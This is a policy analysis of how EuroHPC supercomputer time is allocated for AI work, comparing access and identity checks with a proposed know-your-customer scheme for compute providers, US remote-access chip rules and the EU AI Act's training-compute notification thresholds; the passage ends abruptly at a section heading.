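EuroHPC added new access routes for AI in April 2025, as EuroCC Montenegro's *EuroHPC JU big announcement for Europe's AI ecosystem* (2025) reported. Three are for industrial innovation and one is for science. Researchers in other fields still use the older routes, Regular and Extreme Scale, which offer longer grants after a much slower review.

| Route | Intended users | Basis for the decision | Time to decision | Length of grant |
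|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | SMEs, start-ups and beginners in industry | Eligibility and technical check, in order of arrival | 2 working days | 1 to 3 months |
| Fast Lane | SMEs and start-ups with some experience, up to 50,000 GPU-hours | Short review, in order of arrival | 4 working days | 1 to 3 months |
| Large Scale | Companies with AI projects above 50,000 GPU-hours | Evaluation by a EuroHPC expert panel | About 10 days | 3, 6 or 12 months |
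| AI for Science | Academia, public bodies, and companies in EU-funded research projects | Technical review and peer review | 1 month | 6 months |
| Regular | Researchers who need large-scale computing | Peer review, then Governing Board approval | 4 months | 12 months |
| Extreme Scale | High-impact projects that need extremely large resources | Peer review, then Governing Board approval | 6 months | 12 months |

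Suppose a start-up in Slovenia wants to test a small language model. According to EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025), it can submit a brief application at any time and must choose a single machine. Reviewers check whether the start-up is eligible and the project is technically suitable, but they do not rank it against other applicants. The AI factory that hosts the machine then helps the new user get started.

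If the start-up needs more time, it can use the Fast Lane. EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* promises approval within four working days and limits each application to one machine. Bayern Innovativ, an innovation agency in Bavaria, says applicants must clearly show what they need. The maximum is 50,000 GPU-hours, enough to run about 23 accelerators around the clock for three months, or 400 accelerators, the number that trained EuroLLM-9B, for about five days.

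For more than 50,000 GPU-hours, the start-up has to apply for Large Scale access, which has two deadlines a month. A panel of experts evaluates projects at this level, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025). Evaluation is quick. Stoehr's *AIF User Journey* gives a range of 2 to 10 days for the three industrial routes and notes that EuroHPC JU itself checks eligibility. Speed matters to a young company, which may run out of money during a four-month review. But Large Scale access also offers the most free computing time of the industrial routes, and experts who must finish in ten days cannot examine a project as closely as reviewers with several months.

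EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025) is open to scientists and explicitly covers work on large language models and other foundation models. Reviewers judge excellence, innovation and impact, and the quality of implementation. EuroHPC awards time in the order applications arrive, and successful applicants get access within a month of the deadline. The call had six deadlines in 2026. It offered time on LUMI, Leonardo, MareNostrum 5 and MeluXina, so scientists could get onto the large machines through this comparatively quick procedure.

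Applicants for Regular and Extreme Scale access wait longest. Each route had two deadlines in 2026, and IT4Innovations' *How to access European supercomputers in 2026* gives the maximum time to a decision as four months for Regular and six for Extreme Scale. The Governing Board then formally approves the selected projects, which gives the Commission and the Participating States a formal say before any computing begins. The Board published its approval of one set of Regular projects on 27 July 2026 and of a set of Extreme Scale projects on 17 November. Two smaller routes, Benchmark and Development, let users test and prepare their software.

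### Shares, priorities and exceptions

EuroHPC lets the industrial AI routes use up to 30% of Union time and AI for Science up to 25%. If it applied the industrial cap evenly across its machines, companies on these routes could receive up to 15% of LUMI, or about 16 million GPU-hours a year. Scientists could receive a further 13 million through AI for Science.

The regulation separately caps commercial use at 20% of the Union's time on each machine, which is at most 10% of all time on LUMI and 7% on Vega. Companies pay market prices set by the Governing Board, and EuroHPC uses the income for operating costs.

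Winners of the European Innovation Council's Accelerator challenges pass without further evaluation and have priority on the industrial routes, as do EU-funded research projects under AI for Science. Another EU body has already examined these projects, but only to decide on funding, and its reviewers may not have known how much computing time the projects would later request.

Projects of strategic importance to the EU can bypass the calls. The Executive Director assesses each project and the Governing Board endorses the result. The Board endorsed Destination Earth, an EU programme that builds detailed digital models of the planet, in *Decision of the Governing Board of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking No 65/2024* (2024), which gave the project time for 2025 and 2026. In 2026 it approved the project again for 2027 and 2028. The Executive Director must also grant direct access when the EU requests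 it in an emergency or in a case that the EU considers essential for its security and defence.

EuroHPC awarded about 145 million node-hours to 2,334 projects between December 2021 and October 2025, according to *The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking* (Wood, 2025). A node is one of the servers that make up a supercomputer. That is about 50 projects a month, with an average of 62,000 node-hours each. On a machine with four GPUs per node, that average would be about 250,000 GPU-hours, but many nodes contain only ordinary processors. The average also combines projects of very different sizes, from short software tests to year-long Extreme Scale projects.

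When the allocation ends, users must submit a final report. They also agree to acknowledge the machine in their publications and to present their work at events. Most users who receive free time must share their results under open-science rules, but SMEs working on their own private innovation are exempt. The final report may therefore be the main account of what a start-up did with its allocation, and it arrives after the model is finished.

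### Civilian use, ethics and the AI Act

The 2021 regulation required the use of EuroHPC supercomputers to "focus on civilian applications". In January 2026, *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* removed that phrase from the article on users and left the rest of the paragraph almost unchanged. It also added "security-use needs" to the list of needs that EuroHPC technologies should serve.

The change may have only a limited practical effect. The original law already allowed direct access for security and defence at the EU's request, and its preamble accepted cybersecurity applications with both civilian and military uses. The civilian focus was a general aim, not a test for individual projects. But an allocator who wants to refuse a military project can no longer cite this sentence and would have to rely on the Access Policy, the terms of the call or the centre's own rules.

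The AI for Science call says that it supports AI applications "with a focus on ethical Artificial Intelligence". None of the three criteria listed on the call page concerns ethics or the dangers of a model, though the call refers applicants to further documents for their detailed obligations. The Playground page lists only eligibility and technical assessment.

The 2026 amendment mentions the AI Act in its first recital, as background, but none of its articles makes compliance with the act a condition for using a machine. Developers must still obey the act if it applies to them, but the amendment does not give EuroHPC or the hosting entities the task of checking.

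Security has a firmer legal basis, but the rules mostly protect the machine and its users. The hosting agreement must oblige the centre to keep the supercomputer secure, and users in the same category must receive the same level of security. These rules help keep intruders out, but they do not require anyone to judge whether an approved user is training a dangerous model.

### How countries allocate their own share

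National procedures also rely on applications and scientific review, but each country has its own forms, deadlines and committees. France's system is one of the largest. Its agency GENCI handled 2,489 requests in 2025, more than the number of projects EuroHPC had awarded time to in almost four years. Applicants asked for 171 million GPU-hours and more than 4.6 billion hours on ordinary processor cores. GENCI's eleven thematic committees review larger requests in their fields. The three national centres had more than 6,000 active users from academic and private research.

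Norway, with fewer than six million people, has a much smaller system. Sigma2 runs the national infrastructure, and a resource allocation committee distributes time to researchers twice a year. Sigma2's *Strong growth and new milestones in 2025 set the course ahead* reports nearly 750 projects, almost 2,400 active users and 4.98 million GPU-hours in 2025. That total would fall short of the 7 million H100-hours that a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP requires. The committee will rarely see a request for a very large training run, and an unusually large request would stand out. But Norway also allocates a share of LUMI, where a Norwegian grant could be one of several that a project holds.

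In Czechia, the IT4Innovations centre hosts the supercomputer Karolina, and EuroHPC manages 35% of the machine's time. IT4Innovations runs national grant calls alongside EuroHPC's, so a Czech team can apply to either for hours on the same machine. A team that EuroHPC turns down can still apply through the national call, where different reviewers will assess the project.

Having two routes helps researchers. National reviewers may value a project in the local language that a European panel would rank low, and a small country that helped pay for a machine can make sure its own scientists get to use it. The drawback for an overseer is that a project refused by one allocator can still be approved by the other. The operator may be best placed to notice this, because projects from both routes run on its machine.

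### Pooling national time since 2026

The 2026 amendment mainly concerns AI gigafactories, but it also lets an EU member state give EuroHPC control of part of its computing time on a EuroHPC supercomputer, an AI factory or a gigafactory. The state and EuroHPC set the share and duration in an administrative arrangement. The hours then become Union access time, which EuroHPC must use primarily for start-ups and SMEs.

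Transferring time to EuroHPC reduces the number of allocators only where a country gives up all of its share. If Slovenia transferred its entire 65% of Vega, every new applicant for that machine would apply to EuroHPC. If it transferred 10% of the machine's time, both application procedures would continue, with EuroHPC allocating 45% and Slovenia 55%. The amendment leaves the choice to each country and offers little reward for transferring time, since the donated hours do not count as part of the country's contribution to EuroHPC.

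Countries can also bring in machines that EuroHPC does not own. A member state that finances an advanced AI, supercomputing or quantum facility on its territory can ask for the EuroHPC AI and Compute Infrastructure Seal. EuroHPC must award it if the facility performs at least as well as "any of the established EuroHPC supercomputers". This could mean matching the slowest of them, in which case many national systems could qualify, or matching every one, which would require a facility as fast as JUPITER.

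Once a national facility has the seal, EuroHPC must connect it to its network of machines. The country does not have to share any computing time. EuroHPC manages any hours the country shares as Union time, under the Governing Board's conditions. The national allocator still chooses who uses the hours the country keeps, even though the facility is now part of the European network.

The Union's computing time on AI factories and gigafactories can also go to European projects that develop open frontier models. EuroHPC must choose these projects through an EU-wide competition, and countries may add their own hours. The Frontier AI Grand Challenge, which the EUROPA consortium won, fits this description. A single selection can bring such a project a very large amount of computing time, so the reviewers know from the start that they are choosing the developer of a large model.

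EuroHPC is also connecting the machines through a federation platform. According to Wood, work on it began in January 2025, and it will give each user one digital identity for all AI and supercomputing systems. The identity would build on eIDAS, the EU's framework for electronic identification, and could draw on business registers or the EU's digital wallet. The plan was to link the existing machines in the first quarter of 2026 and add new hosts, AI factories and quantum computers at the end of the year.

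The platform will also handle resource allocations and help to distribute computing jobs. If national allocators used it too, the centres could recognise the same person on LUMI and on MareNostrum 5, which is difficult when each centre issues its own username. But even with a common login, the allocators would still make separate decisions. Twelve of them could each give the same user time on LUMI for their own reasons, and the platform would let that user in.

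## Do the access checks amount to know-your-customer rules?

EuroHPC's access checks overlap with know-your-customer (KYC) rules but do not amount to them. An applicant for a large EuroHPC grant has to explain the project in much more detail than a KYC scheme would require, but gives much less information about who owns the organisation than such a scheme would. Users report their results and centres report machine time, whereas a KYC scheme would have centres report customers who raise concerns.

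### Egan and Heim's scheme

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, made the first full proposal of this kind, addressed to the US government. They were responding to a gap in US export controls, which had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 but still let Chinese companies rent the same chips through the cloud. They opposed a blanket ban on such rentals, partly because customers would move to providers elsewhere. Renting is also easier to control than selling, because a provider can cut off a customer at any time, whereas an exported chip can't be recalled.

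They define a compute provider as any entity that gives access to computing power. This is usually a cloud company, but it can also be a technology company that uses its own chips. A EuroHPC hosting entity would fit the definition too.

The duties would begin at a compute threshold, which Egan and Heim suggest initially setting at the amount used to train the leading models of 2023, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, and reviewing regularly. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Only providers with enough chips to pass the threshold would have to take part. At the speeds assumed earlier, JUPITER could reach GPT-4's level in about 24 days and LUMI in a little over four months, but MeluXina would need more than six years and Vega more than twenty. The smallest hosts would therefore be exempt, even though a developer could combine computing time on their machines with a grant from elsewhere.

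A provider could apply the threshold using the chip-hours it already counts for billing, without reading anyone's code or data. Egan and Heim propose warnings when a customer reaches, for instance, 50% and 80% of the threshold, so that the provider can finish its checks in time. If the customer reaches the threshold without passing the checks, the provider should end access.

Egan and Heim expect few borderline cases, because most customers use very little compute and a handful use enormous amounts. Europe's public AI projects don't fit this pattern well. The full prize for the EUROPA consortium would be roughly 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 60% of GPT-4's training compute. If it all ran on one machine, it would trigger the first warning but perhaps never the second. Counting every hour also overstates the size of the final model, because total use may be two to four times the compute of the training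 run, according to Egan and Heim. Tilde's grant on LUMI was about three times what its finished model needed, which falls within that range.

For each customer above the threshold, the provider would collect the company's name, proof of incorporation, legal form, registered address and tax number, and the names of its directors, senior managers and board members. It would also identify the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the company. Egan and Heim borrow the US Treasury's anti-money-laundering definition, which covers anyone who exercises substantial control or owns at least 25% of the company. The provider would record these people's dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and government identification numbers, and check the information against official registries.

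The customer would also describe in general terms what the compute is for and, where relevant, name anyone to whom it sublets the compute. Egan and Heim admit that a provider can hardly verify the stated purpose, because training a model and running a finished one both take a lot of computing power. They would have the provider look at how the customer's chips are connected and how many hours it uses, and ask questions if these do not match the plan, for example if a customer says it is running a finished model but its usage resembles training.

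Some customers would match a "high-risk" profile set by the government, and the provider would have to report them. The suggested signs include:

- a place on a US sanctions list or on the Entity List, which names organisations subject to special export restrictions
- owners, directors or a board with strong ties to a country of concern
- logins from such a country, or large amounts of data moving to or from it
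- funding from an unclear source
- a request for far more compute than today's leading models need

The provider would keep records of each large request it granted or refused. In a system with many allocators, these records matter because one allocator's refusal is useful information for the next allocator the applicant approaches.

Egan and Heim take much of this from banking, and the history they describe shows why rules need enforcement. American banks had reporting duties under the Bank Secrecy Act, but from 1972 to 1985 regulators did not enforce them and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985, but so did evasion. Banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so some customers split their money across days and accounts, a practice called structuring. A developer could similarly split a training project across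 several compute providers.

Egan and Heim's answer is for providers to share information about customers. In the United States, antitrust law may limit what competitors can tell each other, so they ask the government for guidance and point to cryptographic methods that let two providers identify shared customers without revealing the rest. Public centres do not compete for customers in the same way, but every hosting agreement imposes a duty of confidentiality, with no obvious exception for sharing a list of doubtful applicants.

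How much the scheme would cost is uncertain. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial-crime compliance cost American financial institutions $40.7 billion in 2022. They expect compute checks to cost far less because the checks would affect only a few large customers of a few large companies. This argument is weaker if the threshold is low, because the checks would then cover smaller projects and providers with fewer staff.

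### From an unfinished cloud rule to a rule about chips

The US government proposed a broader version a few months later. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), issued on 29 January by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls, proposed that American providers of infrastructure as a service (rented servers on which customers run their own software) verify the identity of their foreign customers. The proposal rested on two executive orders, one of which was the January 2021 order on malicious cyber activity that Egan and Heim had suggested using for their own scheme.

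The law firm Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* explains that the proposal extended to beneficial owners and to foreign resellers of American cloud services. Each provider would have needed a written customer identification programme. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* notes that the rules also addressed the training of large AI models. According to a summary on the legal news site JD Supra, the government worried that foreign attackers could rent enough computing power to train models that would assist or automate their cyber operations.

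Egan and Heim's scheme would require identification from any customer, American or foreign, above a high compute threshold. The proposed rule would instead have required it from all foreign customers, including a student renting one small server, and exempted American customers even if they were training a frontier model.

Industry objected strongly to the rule. The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, told the Bureau that it had "fatal flaws" and would harm many kinds of businesses, users who value their privacy and, eventually, US national security. The rule has remained a proposal, and AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists it as not enacted. President Trump revoked the second of the two executive orders in January 2025.

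American export controls did not cover most remote access. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power through a cloud is not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, and the bill was awaiting a Senate vote at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026). It would let the Bureau regulate a foreign person's use of controlled chips over a network, but it leaves the choice of chips, countries and licences to the Bureau. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from an AI policy think tank, supports the idea but argues that the Senate text defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

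A second bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, as IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) reported in June. The bill's sponsors say companies need legal clarity before they report a customer to the government.

The Bureau of Industry and Security then acted without waiting for either bill. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere that will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to organisations headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, including China. An organisation also counts if its ultimate parent is headquartered there. Data centres must investigate whether their customers have any direct or indirect ownership or control from these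 places.

The 2024 proposal would have applied to American cloud companies and their resellers. The new rule applies to the chips themselves, so it can cover a public supercomputer in Europe, where all twelve EuroHPC machines use Nvidia or AMD accelerators. If a data centre starts giving such customers significant access after the chips are delivered, its owner, its operator or another party to the change needs a licence. On a EuroHPC machine, the owner and the operator are different bodies.

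Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million TPP. TPP, or total processing performance, is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or about 15,800 TPP, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s.

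That many chips would take a little over a year to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, so the American rule covers much smaller users than the AI Act's threshold does. The smallest hosts still fall outside it. The five smallest EuroHPC machines together have about 580 H100-equivalents, so they could not reach the American threshold even if they gave all their time to Chinese companies. About a sixth of LUMI would be enough to reach it, or about 3% of JUPITER.

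The rule adds up access across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describe as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. EuroHPC's federation platform will give users one identity and help to distribute their jobs. It is unclear whether this makes twelve supercomputers one data centre under the American rule, and they would probably have to share storage as well. The answer could matter to EuroHPC because it is buying new machines. Data centres that already provide significant access to the listed customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or risk restrictions on future chip exports.

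### Getting an account on Vega and on LUMI

The checks described so far concern organisations. A supercomputing centre also has to decide which people may log in, and centres do this differently.

HPC Vega's *EuroHPC Access* sets out a short procedure for access to Slovenia's Vega. Once EuroHPC accepts a proposal, the Slovenian support team emails the applicant to ask for a signed data protection form and a public SSH key. SSH is the standard way to log in to a remote computer. The user creates two matching files, keeps one secret and gives the other, the public key, to the centre. The machine then admits whoever holds the secret file. The support team copies the public key to the centre's identity server, which applicants cannot reach themselves. To change a key, the user emails the team again.

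These steps include no passport check or search of a sanctions list. EuroHPC has already examined the application, so Vega is relying on EuroHPC's judgement of who the applicant is. Vega also relies on email, so someone who had taken over an applicant's mailbox could submit their own key unless the support team confirmed the request another way.

Users of LUMI, the much larger Finnish machine, sign in through MyAccessID, a service of the European research network organisation GÉANT, usually with their university username and password. The university confirms that the person belongs to it, and the centre accepts this confirmation. LUMI's twelve allocators therefore don't each have to establish every user's identity.

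The value of such a login depends on how carefully the university checked the person's identity. REFEDS, a group that coordinates research logins internationally, defines three levels of assurance. At the lowest, people state their own details and confirm an email address. The middle level corresponds to sending a copy of a photo identity document and then speaking to someone by live video. The highest requires a check that the document is genuine and belongs to the person. A centre can require a certain level instead of collecting passports itself, but only if universities record the level and pass it on. Staff usually show a passport when a university hires them, but a guest account may require much less.

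EuroHPC's test of residence or seat does not cover nationality, so a Chinese or Iranian citizen employed by a Slovenian university passes it. The original access policy was stricter for paying customers. According to *EuroHPC JU systems access policies and procedures* (Axner, 2021), commercial use had to be civilian, and countries and persons under an EU embargo could not buy time. EU sanctions are also law in every member state, regardless of any access policy. They forbid making economic resources available to listed persons, directly or through companies those persons own or control. A centre that did not check who owned an applicant could therefore break the law without violating any EuroHPC access condition.

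Terms of use fill some of the remaining gaps. Supercomputing centres commonly forbid users to share accounts and can close the account of anyone who does. CINECA applies one policy to all users of its Italian machines. It could add a question about ownership to its terms without waiting for EuroHPC or the Italian government, but hosts in other countries would not have to do the same.

### The break-ins of May 2020

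An identity check is of little use if someone else can later use the account. In May 2020, supercomputing centres in several European countries, including Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, closed their machines to users after intruders broke in with stolen login credentials. Many researchers have accounts at more than one centre and often store keys for one machine on another, so intruders who stole credentials at one site could use them to break into others.

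A well-run centre could thus verify every applicant's passport and still admit an intruder using a key stolen from a badly protected machine in another country. The account security of connected centres depends on the weakest among them. Many centres have since added a second login step, such as a code from a phone, so a stolen key alone is not enough to log in.

If all the centres accepted a common EuroHPC identity, a thief would need to steal only one login, but a single decision could also lock the thief out everywhere. With separate accounts, each centre has to learn of the theft and remove the key itself. A small centre whose support team handles keys by email may do this quickly during office hours but slowly outside them.

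For compute governance, the episode is more relevant to small, unnoticed jobs than to very large training runs. An intruder who started a job on thousands of accelerators would displace other users, who would complain. A job on a few dozen accelerators under a real researcher's name would attract far less attention.

### The two systems compared

The table compares Egan and Heim's scheme with the checks that surround a EuroHPC allocation.

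| Subject | Egan and Heim's scheme | EuroHPC allocation |
|---|---|---|
| Legal identity | Company documents, directors and identity details of key people, compared with official registries | Organisation in an eligible country and a named project leader; proof of a user's identity varies by centre |
| Ownership and control | Everyone who holds at least 25% or exercises substantial control | No ownership test in the 2021 rule on users; sanctions law and the definition of an SME reach some owners |
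| Purpose | High-level overview, hard to verify | Project description; technical check on every AI route, expert or peer review for larger requests |
| End users behind the applicant | Details of anyone to whom the customer sublets | Personal accounts for team members |
| Monitoring during use | Chip-hours counted against a compute threshold; signs of a changed purpose | Machine time counted against the grant |
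| Reporting | High-risk customers, to the government | Results, to EuroHPC after the project; yearly usage data, to the Governing Board |
| Information shared between providers | Warnings about attempts to avoid the threshold | Common login planned; confidentiality duties limit the rest |

Public centres know more than cloud companies about what their users intend to do, but how much more depends on the access route. An Extreme Scale request requires a scientific case, and no cloud company asks for anything like it. Reviewers can also notice when a plan makes no technical sense. Playground applicants face only the two-day check, and companies that pay for computing time skip scientific review, as Axner explains. A public centre knows roughly as much about these customers as a cloud company would.

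Even a careful review tests only whether the stated project deserves computing time. An applicant who wanted a model for a harmful purpose could submit an excellent proposal for a general language model, and the reviewers would have no reason to doubt it. But the proposal gives an overseer a plan to compare with how the team later uses the machine. If a team received 50,000 GPU-hours for a weather model and its usage looks like language-model training, the overseer can hold the team to its written plan.

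The clearest weakness is ownership. EuroHPC asks where an organisation has its seat, which a company can choose far more easily than it can change its owners. But the KYC rules used for comparison are only proposed. American cloud providers had no duty to verify their customers' identities when Egan and Heim wrote, and the 2024 rule that would have created one has not taken effect. Cloud providers do have one practical advantage, which is that their customers pay. Orders worth tens of millions of dollars go through a sales team, and Egan and Heim suggest that the provider may already investigate such buyers to make sure it gets paid. Payment also usually comes from a bank that has done its own KYC checks, whereas a start-up with a free EuroHPC grant leaves no payment record.

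Public centres seem to know at least as much as cloud providers about how their computers are used once access is granted. Both count accelerator hours, and neither routinely inspects what a customer's program is doing. A public grant has a fixed size and end date, whereas a cloud customer can keep buying hours. When a project on Vega ends, the user cannot submit more jobs and has one month to move the data elsewhere. The project leader must then submit a final report within three months, while cloud customers do not have to report how they used the computers. HPC Vega warns that a missing report may disqualify future proposals from anyone in the research group.

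The report covers results and the user's experience of the machine, and no rule requires the centre to check it against the job records. Once a model's files have left the machine, neither a public centre nor a cloud company can track them.

### A start-up with a foreign parent

A hypothetical company with 20 employees has its seat in Luxembourg and is wholly owned by a technology group based in China. It wants a Fast Lane grant of 50,000 GPU-hours on MareNostrum 5. It passes the country test because its seat is in the EU.

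The grant is for small firms, so ownership does matter here. Under the EU's standard definition, an SME has fewer than 250 staff and limited turnover or assets, and a company must include the figures of any business that controls it. A large Chinese parent would therefore push the start-up over the limit, but a wealthy investor without a large business would not. The test measures the owner's size, regardless of location, and was not designed to identify who controls the work.

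Egan and Heim's full scheme would not examine this start-up either, because its grant yields only about 7 × 10²² FLOP, less than half a percent of GPT-4's training compute. If the company later requested an amount near the threshold, the provider would trace its owners to China and might have to report it. To cover smaller customers, Egan and Heim suggest combining their scheme with light checks on everyone who rents servers.

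Under the American chip rule, the start-up's access counts towards the limit of 12 million TPP because its ultimate parent is in China. Spread evenly over three months, the grant would occupy about 23 H100s, or 3% of the limit. But TPP measures the processing capacity a customer can use at one time, while a grant in GPU-hours limits only the total. If the start-up used the whole grant in one burst, it could occupy 760 H100s for almost three days and reach the limit. A cap on the size of a single job would prevent this.

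The centre would also have to add up all its users with parent companies in the listed countries, including those that came through a national allocator. It can't do this unless someone has asked each company who owns it. Companies should be able to answer easily because, as Egan and Heim point out, they already keep this information for their banks. Under the present arrangement, EuroHPC and the national allocators could each ask on their own forms, but if even one allocator left the question out, the centre's total would be incomplete.

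### A visitor on a university account

Ownership checks are of little use with a university, which usually has no owners in the commercial sense. The difficulty with universities is establishing who is actually using the supercomputer.

A professor in Ljubljana with a EuroHPC grant might host a doctoral student from a foreign university for three months. If the student receives a personal account, the centre learns the student's name. With home-institution login, the centre may see only an affiliation with the university in Ljubljana, because that university issued the guest account. The student's real employer, which may also benefit from the work, may not appear in any record.

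If the professor lends the student a login, the centre's records show the student's work as the professor's. This probably breaks the terms of use, but it saves a week of forms, and a second login step does not prevent it when the two share an office. The centre would not know of the student's visit, though the university might.

Access can also outlast the visit. When the student leaves, the university should close the guest account, which will block any login that depends on it. But an SSH key already stored at the centre can keep working until somebody removes it or the project ends. Removing it in time depends on the professor remembering to write to the centre.

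A KYC scheme built for companies would handle this case no better. The university would pass every test of identity and control, and the warning signs that Egan and Heim list concern directors and senior managers, not doctoral students. Extending them to everyone with ties to a country of concern would flag a large share of ordinary research groups, which recruit internationally. Public centres have more information about their users because they register individual researchers, while a cloud company may know only the firm that pays.

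Two of Egan and Heim's other signs, the location of logins and large transfers of data, could reveal a visitor who has gone home and kept the key. A centre can see where its users connect from, but it would still have to tell the former visitor apart from a team member spending a week at a conference in the visitor's home city.

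## Who must report a large training run?

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a model must report a large training run to the European Commission, wherever it trained the model. The provider is the organisation that develops the model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. The Act does not require the operator of the supercomputer to report anything.

### What changes at 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP

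The AI Act has special rules for general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission expects a model to be general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate text, speech, or images or video from a text prompt. A weather model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would not meet these criteria because it generates none of these outputs. Much of the scientific work on EuroHPC machines therefore stays outside the rules, however much compute it uses.

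The Commission had proposed a lower figure in its public consultation. It raised it because the example models below 10²³ FLOP came from academic groups and research non-profits, and it considered them unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover. The higher figure excludes small research models such as OpenEuroLLM's reference models, but not the larger public models compared earlier.

A provider whose training run exceeds 10²³ FLOP does not have to report the run, but it must keep technical documentation that the AI Office can request, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

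The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and classifies it as a model with systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission will base its enforcement on its guidelines, but they do not bind providers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

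### Which computation counts

The Commission has developers count compute differently at the two thresholds. For 10²³ FLOP, a developer counts only the computation that directly updated the model's parameters. For 10²⁵ FLOP, it counts nearly all the computation that contributed to the model's capabilities.

| Counts towards 10²⁵ FLOP | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | Evaluations and safety tests |
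| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training any existing weights that the developer merges or starts from | Training a parent model used in distillation |
| | Exploratory research and failed experiments |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as reward models |

Generating synthetic data can use up much of the threshold. Suppose a model with 400 billion active parameters generates 10 trillion tokens of training text for a new model. Generating text requires only the forward pass, so this takes 2 × 4 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. All of this compute counts even if the developer keeps only the best tenth of the text, so 80% of the threshold is used before the new model's own training begins. The developer does not have to count any of this compute if it makes the data public.

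The operator of a supercomputer can't work out the legal total from its own records. Its GPU-hours include experiments that the Commission doesn't count, and they leave out the compute that the developer used to generate synthetic data on another machine.

### Starting from someone else's model

Many public projects will modify a published model instead of training a new one. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission treats the modifier as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as training the original did. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as an exceptional case. The new provider's paperwork covers only the modification. However, if the original model had systemic risk, so does the new one, and the modifier must notify the Commission.

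If the modifier cannot find out or estimate how much compute the original model took to train, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for one without. The lower threshold, 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, is about half of what a single Fast Lane grant on H100s can supply, so even a start-up with a small allocation could become a provider.

The rule has the opposite effect when the original model is very large. A third of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly more than the estimated compute in the EUROPA consortium's full prize. A project could use the entire prize to modify Llama and have nothing to notify under this test, although a new model trained with the same compute would exceed the threshold. The Commission could still object, because the one-third fraction is only indicative and the Commission's underlying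 concern is a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or risk.

A smaller run can trigger the duty to notify if it starts from a model just below the threshold. Training Apertus-70B took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A team that trained it further with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP would use more than one third of that amount and so become the provider. The compute used to train the original model also counts, so the total would be 1.03 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the team would apparently have to notify. The further training would use about 2.8 million H100-hours at the computing centre, well short of the 7 million needed for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

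### When the two weeks begin

The European Commission's *Article 52*, an official copy of the notification rule as it stood on 27 July 2026, requires the provider to notify without delay, and within two weeks at most. The two weeks start when the model meets the requirement or when "it becomes known that it will be met".

A provider can know this early because, according to recital 112 of the Act, training a general-purpose model takes considerable planning, including allocating compute in advance. The European Commission concludes that providers should estimate the total before they start the main pretraining run. If the estimate is above 10²⁵ FLOP, they should notify the Commission then. If it is below, they should keep track of their compute in case the model exceeds the threshold later, for example during fine-tuning.

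The recital suits public supercomputers especially well, because a EuroHPC project has its plan and grant before it starts. It may be unclear when the developer "knows", though, because a large project may depend on several grants that arrive months apart. The Commission's test is whether the provider can reasonably foresee that the model is reasonably likely to exceed the threshold.

Early notice matters because JUPITER could finish a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 12 days. If the two-week notification period began only when the model reached that threshold, the Commission might hear of the run after it had ended. Even if the period began when the developer learned of its allocation, a developer that started training at once could finish before it had to notify the Commission.

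The notice can be short. It should give the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and describe how the provider reached the estimate. The guidelines do not require the name or location of the machine, though a provider that estimates from hardware use would have to describe the chips and the running time. Given the 30% error margin, a provider that honestly expects to use 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP could use 1.17 × 10²⁵, but it would have to notify once its monitoring showed this.

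### The operator of the machine

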